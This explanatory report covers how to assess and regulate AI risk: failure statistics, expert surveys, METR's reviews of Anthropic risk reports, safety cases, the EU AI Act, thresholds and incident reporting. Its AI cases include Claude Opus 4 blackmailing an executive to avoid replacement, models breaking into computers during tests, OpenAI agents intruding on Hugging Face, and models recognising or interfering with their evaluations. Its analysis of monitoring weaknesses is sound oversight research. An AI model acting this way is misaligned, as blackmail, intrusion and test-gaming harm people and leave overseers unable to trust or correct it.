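| Risk | Does the system stay the same? | Are there failures to count? | Are the uses known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty pump controller | Yes, for years | Yes | Yes |
| Biased welfare algorithm | Mostly | Yes, if the agency checks its refusals | Yes |
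| AI agent that maintains a cloud service | No, suppliers keep updating the model | Few | Partly |
| Cyberattack with a general-purpose model | No, and attackers adapt | Some | No |
| Loss of control over advanced AI | No, the system does not exist yet | None of the full event | No |
| Slow weakening of society | No | Yes, but with many causes | No |

Multiplying a disaster's probability by its cost does not help much without a failure rate from which to estimate the probability. Suppose assessors agree that a disaster would cost £1 trillion, but put its probability anywhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 a year. The expected loss is then somewhere between £1 million a year, which could justify hiring ten inspectors, and £1 billion a year, which could justify founding a large agency.

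Even a model's developer can struggle to count its failures. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computers, and found three. In August it found a fourth in a set of records the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Four cases in that many records do not give a failure rate that applies elsewhere. All four happened in tests that were built by the same outside partner and that a configuration error had connected to the open internet.

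### What clean tests prove

If a system has never failed, an assessor can still put an upper limit on its failure rate. Suppose it fails with probability p on each use. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the assessor rules out any failure rate that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely, so the limit is the value of p at which:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

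When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A water operator therefore needs 3,000 failure-free days to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

A company that runs 3,000 tests of a chatbot without a failure can be 95% confident that the chatbot fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If customers use it 100,000 times a day, that still allows up to 100 failures a day, though the true number may be zero. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the company would need 300,000 tests without a failure, and for one a year, about 110 million. A limit of 100 failures a day might be acceptable if the chatbot suggests recipes, but not if it can delete a hospital's patient records.

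Researchers testing for dangerous behaviour often run few tests, because each one may involve a long simulated task. A follow-up to a well-known study of misbehaving agents ran each model 20 times in a scenario, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026). A model that behaved well in all 20 runs could still misbehave about 14% of the time. The researchers warned against using so few runs to rank the models' general safety.

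### How the limit stops applying

The formula applies only to the system the company tested, under the conditions of those tests. If the company updates the model, the count of tests restarts at zero. The company's engineers may have good reasons to think the new version is as safe as the old one, but that is a judgement about the update, and the 3,000 tests do not support it.

New uses have a similar effect. Suppose the company tested its chatbot on ordinary customers' questions, and then pharmacists' questions about drug doses grow to 1% of its traffic. If the chatbot gets a fifth of those questions wrong, it fails on 0.2% of all uses, or 200 times a day. That is twice the supposed maximum, although the model has not changed and nobody made a mistake in the tests.

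A model can also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Suppose it recognises nine in ten of the 3,000 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 300 are then informative, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 1 in 100, or 1,000 failures a day. The testers would not know this, because all 3,000 results look the same, and running more tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

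One well-known test may already have this weakness. In 2025, researchers put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company whose staff planned to replace it, and in one version it tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that several later models had never done so in the original test. Exame reports that the company also warned that the models' prior knowledge of the test could have affected the results. The improvement may be real, since Anthropic had also changed how it trained its models, but the score alone doesn't show whether a model behaves better or knows the test.

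Anthropic has warned that even the order of the options in a multiple-choice question can change safety scores, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. The company also told investors in October that AI systems, including its own, had tried to interfere with the mechanisms that evaluate them, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. Engineers have little experience of allowing for such interference because conventional machines, such as pumps, don't do this.

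### The evidence dilemma

A government without a known failure rate has to choose between acting early on weak evidence, when it may spend its money on the wrong problem, and waiting for strong evidence, which may come from a disaster. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma.

Suppose a safeguard costs £1 billion, takes two years to set up, and would prevent a disaster costing £200 billion. If the disaster has a 5% chance of happening, the expected loss is £10 billion and the safeguard is a bargain. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is £200 million and the safeguard is a waste of money. Officials could spend a year studying the risk first. That makes sense if the research would narrow the range of estimates and the disaster is unlikely to happen during the three years needed for the study and setup. Fast progress makes both conditions harder to meet. At the pace METR reported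 in November, developers would have long since replaced the models being studied by the time the researchers reported their findings.

Some of the best evidence also appears only after a model's release. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the company's evidence. It agreed because of what had emerged since the release, including its own test results and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. In an earlier review of a report on sabotage by the same model, METR (2026) also based some of its confidence on weeks of public use without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence that a model is safe, but if the model were dangerous, the public could be harmed before reviewers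 learned of the danger.

Early action is not always right. An expensive rule aimed at the wrong threat wastes money and public patience, and governments are slow to repeal rules. Acting early is much less risky when measures are cheap and easy to reverse, such as requiring companies to report incidents, which would also produce some of the missing evidence.

### What Britain's risk assessment leaves out

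Officials sometimes leave uncertain risks out of their assessments. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, the basis of the government's public risk register, ranks threats by likelihood and impact. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), the assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. It also treats AI as a chronic pressure on the country rather than a possible cause of a sudden emergency.

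These limits are practical, because civil servants cannot plan for every conceivable disaster and a likelihood for something ten years away would be mostly guesswork. But the two-year limit excludes long-term risks because they are distant, even if they are not especially improbable. In one forecasting tournament, participants put the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century at roughly 3%. Spread evenly over 75 years, that is about 1 in 2,500 a year, or 40 times Britain's minimum likelihood. The estimate may be far too high, but an assessor who looks only two years ahead has no reason to check it.

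Ranking a risk first does not guarantee good preparation for it. Britain ranked pandemic influenza as its highest risk from 2008 to 2020, and a pandemic did come, but with a different virus. The plans had not allowed for the detail that mattered most, which was that people without symptoms were spreading it.

### What 272 experts believe

Experts can estimate a risk that nobody can measure. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts from around the world in late 2025 about 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to AI that pursues its own goals. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the others, and exchanging reasons clears up disagreements that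 come only from misreading a question.

The experts spread their probabilities for each risk over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. If organisations and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. Dangerous capabilities had the highest probability at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21% and concentration of power at 18%. With "pragmatic" countermeasures, five risks stayed above 10%, including environmental harm and inequality, and all 24 stayed above 5%.

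These alarming numbers are partly due to how catastrophe was defined. American government agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so a million deaths would be equivalent to over $10 trillion, at least 100 times the financial threshold. Hurricane Katrina alone cost more than $100 billion, so an expert who gave a 15% chance of catastrophe might have been thinking of financial losses on the scale of a major hurricane. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have imagined different kinds of harm.

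The figures are also averages, so a minority of experts can raise them. If 30 of 272 experts said 90% and the other 242 said 2%, the average would be nearly 12%. The risks also overlap, so their figures cannot be combined as if they were independent. For example, an AI-designed biological weapon would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%.

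Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies, and they use 10% only as a convenient threshold for comparison. Calibration would require a track record of similar forecasts, and there is none for AI catastrophes. People willing to answer three rounds of questions about AI risk may also be more worried about it than those who are not. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the data or the analysis.

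Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing critics of environmental alarmism, goes further. It calls on analysts to examine the pathways to a catastrophe and the assumptions behind numbers that only seem precise. The critics claim no expertise in AI, but their advice is sound. The survey is most useful for comparing risks, because the same people rated all 24 on the same scale, though the leading risks are too close together to rank. It is weak support for any law that depends on whether a probability is 5% or 20%.

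### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Companies that cannot count failures have begun to publish long arguments for their risk assessments. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models, covering February to July. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary, notes that the rating in the previous report was "very low".

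The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) depends on eight claims, of which these are the most important:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they have kept hidden.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
3. Severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour without anyone noticing is very unlikely.
4. Misalignment that appears only in certain situations would probably do little harm.
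5. Monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or occasional misalignment, and are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the pervasive kind.

For the third claim, Anthropic drew on its experience with earlier models, training processes it had deliberately designed to go wrong, how it had trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. It also listed ways it could be wrong. The models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believed, their abilities might change suddenly with scale, and they might recognise tests more often than it thought.

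The steps in this argument provide less assurance if they can fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance of undetected pervasive misalignment and a 40% chance that the safeguards would fail to contain it. If these failures are independent, the risk is 2% for a model capable of catastrophe. But a model that can hide its aims from testers is probably also better than average at evading monitors. If that raised the safeguards' chance of failure to 80%, the risk would double to 4%.

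On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

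The reason for the "low" verdict matters more than the verdict itself. Good safeguards might still work on next year's models, but limited capability is the one protection that developers are working to remove. METR's reasoning implies that the problem has mostly not arrived yet, but a reader who saw only the word "low" could think that Anthropic had solved it for the time being.

There are reasons to doubt the review as well. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it removed nothing. After the company's comments, METR made minor edits and improved part of its method but changed none of its conclusions. Access to AI companies still depends on the companies' own policies, which leaves reviewers far less independent than bank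 examiners, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. These conditions would tend to soften criticism, so they make METR's complaints more credible and its agreement less so.

METR's other reviews follow a similar pattern. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepted the February report's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research, but not the evidence for it. According to the review, the report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because the model had reached the top of most tests. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all given the reassuring answer, up to 17% of all staff could have disagreed. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

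In November, after its closer study inside the company, METR examined the August report's claims about automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Both versions can be accurate, but a regulator would need the private one to see how close the company's estimate was to two.

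### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to make the argument, and a regulator or other reviewer checks it for flaws. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms in the 1990s, after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

An argument suits AI better than a table of failure rates because it can combine different kinds of evidence and its assumptions can be written out. An early example is Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which they wrote as practice for possible future obligations. They judged the risk from Anthropic's summer 2025 models to be very low but not negligible, and published the report with an internal review and a review by METR. A reader who disagrees with such a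 report can at least point to the step that is wrong.

People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found it full of errors. Those who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for more than 30 years.

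A premise of a risk assessment can also be false without anyone noticing. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, as a safeguard against chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed an 11-month gap in these classifiers that the company had missed, and revised its earlier assessment of the risk. An outside reviewer who read the company's risk argument during those months would have found nothing wrong with its logic. Reviewers therefore need to inspect the safeguards themselves as well as the descriptions of them.

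### Assessments with expiry dates

An assessment of a changing system should expire, as a car's roadworthiness certificate does. This could happen on a fixed date or when something important changes, such as the model, its tools or its users. Anthropic and METR have used a version of the second approach. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic's pilot report also applied to future models, but only within limits it specified in advance.

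Zvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now plans a new risk report every three to six months, but can change this policy whenever it likes. In its June 2026 progress report, METR considers regular company-wide assessments more promising than one assessment for each model release. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, and a check tied to releases would miss that internal use.

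Six months may still be too long, because on METR's trend the length of task that AI can complete more than triples in that time. The August report assessed models as of mid-July, so METR's two reviews were already out of date when it published them in October and November. By then, that task length would have roughly doubled.

More frequent reviews would need more reviewers, but not impossibly many. METR's closer study of Anthropic took four people 11 weeks. Doing the same twice a year at a dozen companies would take about 1,060 person-weeks, or about 23 people working full-time. Finding staff with the right skills would be hard, and getting companies to give them access would be harder. Expiry dates can also lead to routine renewals, in which the company changes the date on last year's argument and the reviewer signs it.

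### Planning responses instead of ranking risks

Scenario planners describe several possible futures and ask how well their arrangements would work in each, so they do not need to estimate how likely each future is. The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, describes five. Mengesha and colleagues object that it does not say what the government would have to do in them.

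They propose capability-based planning, which defence and disaster agencies already use. A capability in this sense is something that a government can do in a crisis, not something that an AI system can do. The method has four steps:

1. Planners write scenarios for each kind of crisis and vary a few yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm. Three such features give eight combinations. The aim is to cover very different cases, whether or not they are likely.
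2. They list possible responses, each consisting of an action and a target, such as containing a model or cutting off its computing power.
3. For each scenario, they judge whether a response would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rate its effectiveness and its side effects.
4. They choose a rule, such as preferring responses that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire, and use it to set priorities.

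Even without knowing how likely an unreleased model is to copy itself onto rented cloud computers, a government can ask who would notice if it did, which agency would take charge, and whether that agency could legally order the cloud company to shut the machines down. If the agency lacks that power, the government has found a gap that it can close.

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. In their ratings, a government would need to prepare 12 of 13 responses in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, so a single gap could defeat the whole response. Coordination, both within a government and with other countries, ranked near the top under every rule except one, which counted only responses able to stop a crisis outright and favoured containing AI systems already in use. If that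 pattern holds, officials who disagree about the likelihood of a catastrophe could still agree on the inexpensive steps of naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis and checking that it has working contacts at the AI companies.

Mengesha and colleagues treat their specific rankings as tentative. In their small trial, they rated only 13 of the 65 responses on their list, with no more than two raters per response, and they did the rating themselves. To complete the exercise, experts would have to assess 65 responses in 28 scenarios, or 1,820 combinations, on several criteria each.

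Choosing scenarios still involves judging what matters, even when no probabilities are attached. A scenario library with ten cyberattacks and two losses of control in effect gives cyberattacks five times the weight. American planners made a similar mistake in the 2000s, when 12 of their 15 national scenarios involved terrorism and the resulting list of responses was skewed towards it. The method also does not set a date or a trigger for spending, so a government that completed the exercise would know which powers and teams it lacked, but not how soon it would need them.

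## How rules can be made to change with the technology

Lawmakers face the same timing problem as crisis planners. It is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, a government can easily change how it develops but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In 1905 a city could easily have restricted cars, but hardly anyone foresaw smog. By 1955 the smog was obvious, but many people lived in suburbs they could reach only by car.

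The evidence dilemma concerns how much proof to wait for, and Collingridge argues that the remedy gets more expensive during the wait. A water company can decline to buy an AI controller today at no cost. If it buys one and its operators forget how to run the pumps, removing the controller ten years later will mean retraining the whole staff. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, similarly argues that infrastructure, working routines and markets can lock a whole economy into a course before governments respond. Herrera does not test this conceptual argument on data.

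Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. The advice in the book is to make decisions that people can correct later, and to keep the ability to change a technology even after it has spread. Lawmakers can do something similar by deciding in advance what will make a rule tighten, loosen or come up for review. Four devices do this for AI:

| Device | Trigger | Who decides | What follows |
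|---|---|---|---|
| Rules by area of use | Someone sells AI for a listed purpose | Legislators write the list, and the seller applies it first | Testing, record-keeping and human oversight |
| Compute threshold | Training takes more than a set amount of computation | Legislators set the number, and the developer does the counting | Evaluations and risk management for the model itself |
| Capability threshold | Tests show, or cannot rule out, a dangerous ability | Usually the developer | Tighter security or a limited release |
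| Incident reports and scheduled review | A harmful event, or a date | The developer reports, and officials respond | A repair, and sometimes a new rule |

### Rules by area of use

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses. A stand-alone AI system is high-risk if its intended use is on a list covering eight areas, including hiring, border control and critical infrastructure. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must then manage its risks, test its accuracy, keep records and make sure people can oversee it.

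The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add a use to the list without a new law, but only within the eight areas and only if the use is at least as risky as those already listed. Adding a ninth area would require a new law. The first annual review of the list, the Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), explains these limits.

In critical infrastructure, AI counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft guidance, lists as high-risk an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water system and a tool that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water. It excludes software that forecasts electricity demand and a tool that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that errors in the imbalance forecasts could affect the grid's stability,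 but excludes the tool because it considers the link to the harm indirect.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. Under the amendment, whether a system has a safety function depends on the purpose its provider gives it, and systems meant only for "performance optimisation", "service efficiency" or "automation" have none. In the invented story of the hilltop reservoir, a demand forecast emptied the tank, but the company that sold the forecasting tool could truthfully have described its purpose as cheaper pumping. The tool would therefore probably escape the high-risk duties.

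The narrow definition has a reasonable purpose. If every program in a waterworks were classified as high-risk, a small utility's suppliers would spend much of their time on paperwork. A forecasting error should also do no harm if a float switch works independently of the forecast. The Commission's guidance repeatedly relies on such separate safeguards, but it classifies one tool at a time, so it does not show whether a safeguard depends on the same forecast.

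During the annual review, several respondents to a public consultation asked the Commission to extend the infrastructure category to systems that keep services reliable. The Commission left the high-risk list unchanged and decided to monitor the question. Many member states had told it that changes were premature because the high-risk rules did not apply yet and nobody had experience of them. Any review scheduled before a rule applies has this weakness, because there is no evidence yet of how well the rule works.

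The review also examined 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half were outside the Act or already covered by other EU law. The Commission looked more closely at about 30% and found one potential gap. The Act did not ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. Legislators put a ban in the Digital Omnibus, and the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. So the EU can add a rule within months when a harm is visible and has identifiable victims, but a review of reported incidents cannot find harms that have not happened yet.

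### The postponement of the high-risk rules

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The Digital Omnibus moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The EU said it delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

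The Commission originally proposed that the duties on listed uses start six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and in December 2027 at the latest. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to plan on a further extension, because the new dates do not depend on the standards. Fixed dates give companies certainty, but the duties cannot start sooner if the standards are ready early or if AI becomes more dangerous than expected.

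Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only gained time. Raposo thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, but someone who thinks it requires too little could make the same criticism, because delaying a badly designed rule does not improve it.

Older systems get a further concession. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the new date can keep selling that type without the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. If a supplier launches a grid controller in November 2027, private utilities could still be installing it in 2035 with no obligation to meet the Act's requirements. The rule also gives suppliers a reason to keep an old design unchanged, even when a new one would be safer. But engineers can build up a useful failure record for a controller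 that stays the same for eight years. The concession is riskier when a system's surroundings change, as the town's water use did in the reservoir story.

### Thresholds of training compute

Sinha objected in 2023 that some AI risks are not tied to an area of use. The final Act partly addresses this with separate rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, their developers have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, and developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. *GPAI models*, an unofficial guide, quotes the main ones: evaluating the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reducing systemic risks, and reporting serious incidents. If a model counts as a systemic risk and is good at finding flaws in software, its developer has these duties whether the buyer runs a hospital or a games studio.

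The main test is the amount of computation used in training. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the legal text as of July 2026, under which a model presumably has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimals. Engineers often estimate the total as:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

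As in the scaling laws, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites an estimate that training on this scale costs tens of millions of euros, so the rule initially affected a handful of companies.

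Computation makes a convenient trigger because a developer knows its budget before training starts, while nobody can test a model that does not exist. A number is also harder to argue about than a judgement of danger. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed for an ability falls by half every h months, the amount needed after t months is:

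C(t) = 10²⁵ × 2^(−t/h)

Suppose the computation needed to reach a given ability halves every year. After three years, an ability that once took 10²⁵ operations takes an eighth as many, or 1.25 × 10²⁴. A developer can then build a model as capable as the ones that worried legislators while staying well below the threshold.

The measured rate is faster than that. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from models published between 2012 and 2023 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates a threefold improvement each year, equivalent to a halving about every seven and a half months.

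| Halving time | Computation needed after three years | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | About 1/6 |
| 12 months (the example) | 1.25 × 10²⁴ | 1/8 |
| 8 months (central estimate) | 4.4 × 10²³ | About 1/23 |
| 5 months | 6.8 × 10²² | About 1/147 |

At the central estimate, if a model cost €50 million to train, training an equally good one three years later would cost about €2 million, even if chips became no cheaper. Many more companies and universities could afford it. But Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and the computation needed for a particular dangerous skill could fall faster or slower.

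The threshold also misses abilities that a model gains after its main training. For this reason, Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, thinks that rules tied only to the scale of training are likely to be incomplete.

The Act allows exceptions to its threshold in both directions. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the developer of a model above the threshold can try to show that it poses no systemic risk. The threshold works best as a simple first filter, but someone still has to identify the smaller models that pose a systemic risk.

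The Commission can also change the threshold itself through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months. Deciding whether to raise or lower it is harder. To keep covering models as capable as those that 10²⁵ operations could produce at the start, the Commission would have to cut the threshold to about a twenty-third of its original level after three years. But the official aim is to single out the most advanced models. If the largest training runs grow 4.5-fold a year, as one estimate suggests, they will be about 91 times as large after three years, and the Commission would need to raise the threshold sharply to cover only the leading models.

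The EU AI Act lets the Commission raise or lower the Act's training compute threshold. Raising it makes sense if the danger always lies with the newest models, since society may have adapted to the older ones. Lowering it makes sense if the danger is a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a weapon, which stays just as dangerous when it takes less compute to achieve. A single threshold cannot both track the newest models and keep covering a fixed ability as the compute it requires falls.

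### Capability thresholds

An alternative is to regulate what a model can do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines the most advanced AI by its capabilities, with no fixed limit on size. The report comes from the World Internet Conference, a China-based international body, and had contributors from several continents. It recommends setting capability thresholds before release wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Xavier suggests similar "if-then" triggers for public bodies, which would automatically start stricter access controls, independent review or a suspension once a certain ability or pattern of incidents appears.

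Since 2023, AI companies have voluntarily adopted rules that tighten as their models become more capable. A company names a dangerous ability, tests each new model for it, and commits to stronger safeguards if the model has it. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with tighter security and extra safeguards against its use in developing chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed its threshold for these measures, but could not rule it out.

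Measurements near a threshold are often ambiguous, so a threshold needs a rule for whether safeguards apply when the result is uncertain. Anthropic's recent early-warning threshold for automated research was whether AI had doubled the pace of the company's progress. METR estimated that AI had multiplied the pace by just under two, with a margin of error extending well above that. Safeguards are due now if the rule requires them once the company can no longer rule out a doubling, but not if it requires them only once the company is confident that a doubling has occurred.

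It also needs a safety margin, because a model can improve between tests and safeguards take time to install. If an ability doubles every d months, tests are m months apart and safeguards take s months, the warning level should be:

warning level = danger level × 2^(−(m + s)/d)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI agent becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person 100 hours. The company developing it tests every three months and needs six months to install safeguards, so it needs up to nine months' warning. If the length of tasks the agent can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as in METR's latest trend, the warning level should be about 18 hours. If it doubles every seven months, 41 hours would be enough. A company that set the level at 90 hours would probably still be installing safeguards when the agent became dangerous.

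The larger weakness is that the company usually sets the threshold, runs the test, judges the result and can rewrite the policy. In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. TIME reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this promise in version 3, arguing that stopping alone while rivals continued would help nobody. In the April 2025 version of its policy, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection, though it promised to say so publicly.

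The companies have a point, since if a careful developer pauses, a careless one could take the lead. But this means voluntary commitments are weakest when keeping them would most disadvantage a developer. Sinha made the same argument about countries. Regulators can fix part of the problem by writing the thresholds into law, so that rivals must follow them too, although a law is slower to correct if a threshold proves wrong.

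### Incident reports and scheduled reviews

Some American states let AI companies write their own safety policies but require them to publish and follow those policies. Under California's law, which took effect in January 2026, a large developer can change its policy, even to weaken it, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The states also make developers report dangerous events. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and NBC 5 Chicago's *New Illinois law aims to prevent AI catastrophes before they happen* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill.

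| State | In force | Deadline for reporting a critical incident | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| Illinois | January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

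Illinois will be the first state to require outside audits, so companies won't be the only ones checking their own work. The fines are small for companies of this size. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, so a $3 million fine is less than an hour's revenue. Publicity, lawsuits and the audits probably give developers a stronger reason to comply.

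The great advantage of incident reporting over thresholds is that officials do not have to predict which ability will cause trouble, because they learn it from the reports. Incidents also persuade legislators. State representative Daniel Didech, speaking in support of the Illinois law, cited the use of AI to attack a municipal water and drainage utility, apparently referring to the intrusion near Monterrey. That attack did not reach the pumps, so it served as a warning and did little harm.

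Reporting fails when nobody notices the incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. Anthropic found its own models' intrusions only when it searched old test records. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't help in such cases, and can even give a company a reason not to look. Requiring companies to monitor for incidents would help more than shortening the deadline from 72 hours to 24. Companies should report near misses too, because they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

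Officials also have to act on what they receive. The AI Act gives national authorities seven days to take appropriate measures after a report of a serious incident with a high-risk system, according to *Chapter IX*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of that part of the Act. But the EU postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk along with the rest, so this requirement will cover few incidents before December 2027.

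Rules also need a date on which someone must reconsider them even if nothing has gone wrong. Under the Act's original schedule, listed on the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission reviews the bans and the high-risk uses every year, the eight areas by August 2028, and the whole Act by August 2029, with the last two reviews repeating every four years. Four years is about as long as the public has had ChatGPT. The first yearly review came out in May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force, and its data stopped a year before publication. Xavier proposes reviews every three or six months inside public bodies. A regulator with delegated powers might keep up that pace, though a legislature could hardly do so.

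### The case for resilience

All four devices are based on the idea that governments should watch AI and tighten its rules as it changes. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would put more of the effort into changing society. They consider AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations change more slowly, and that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on this than on progress in the technology.

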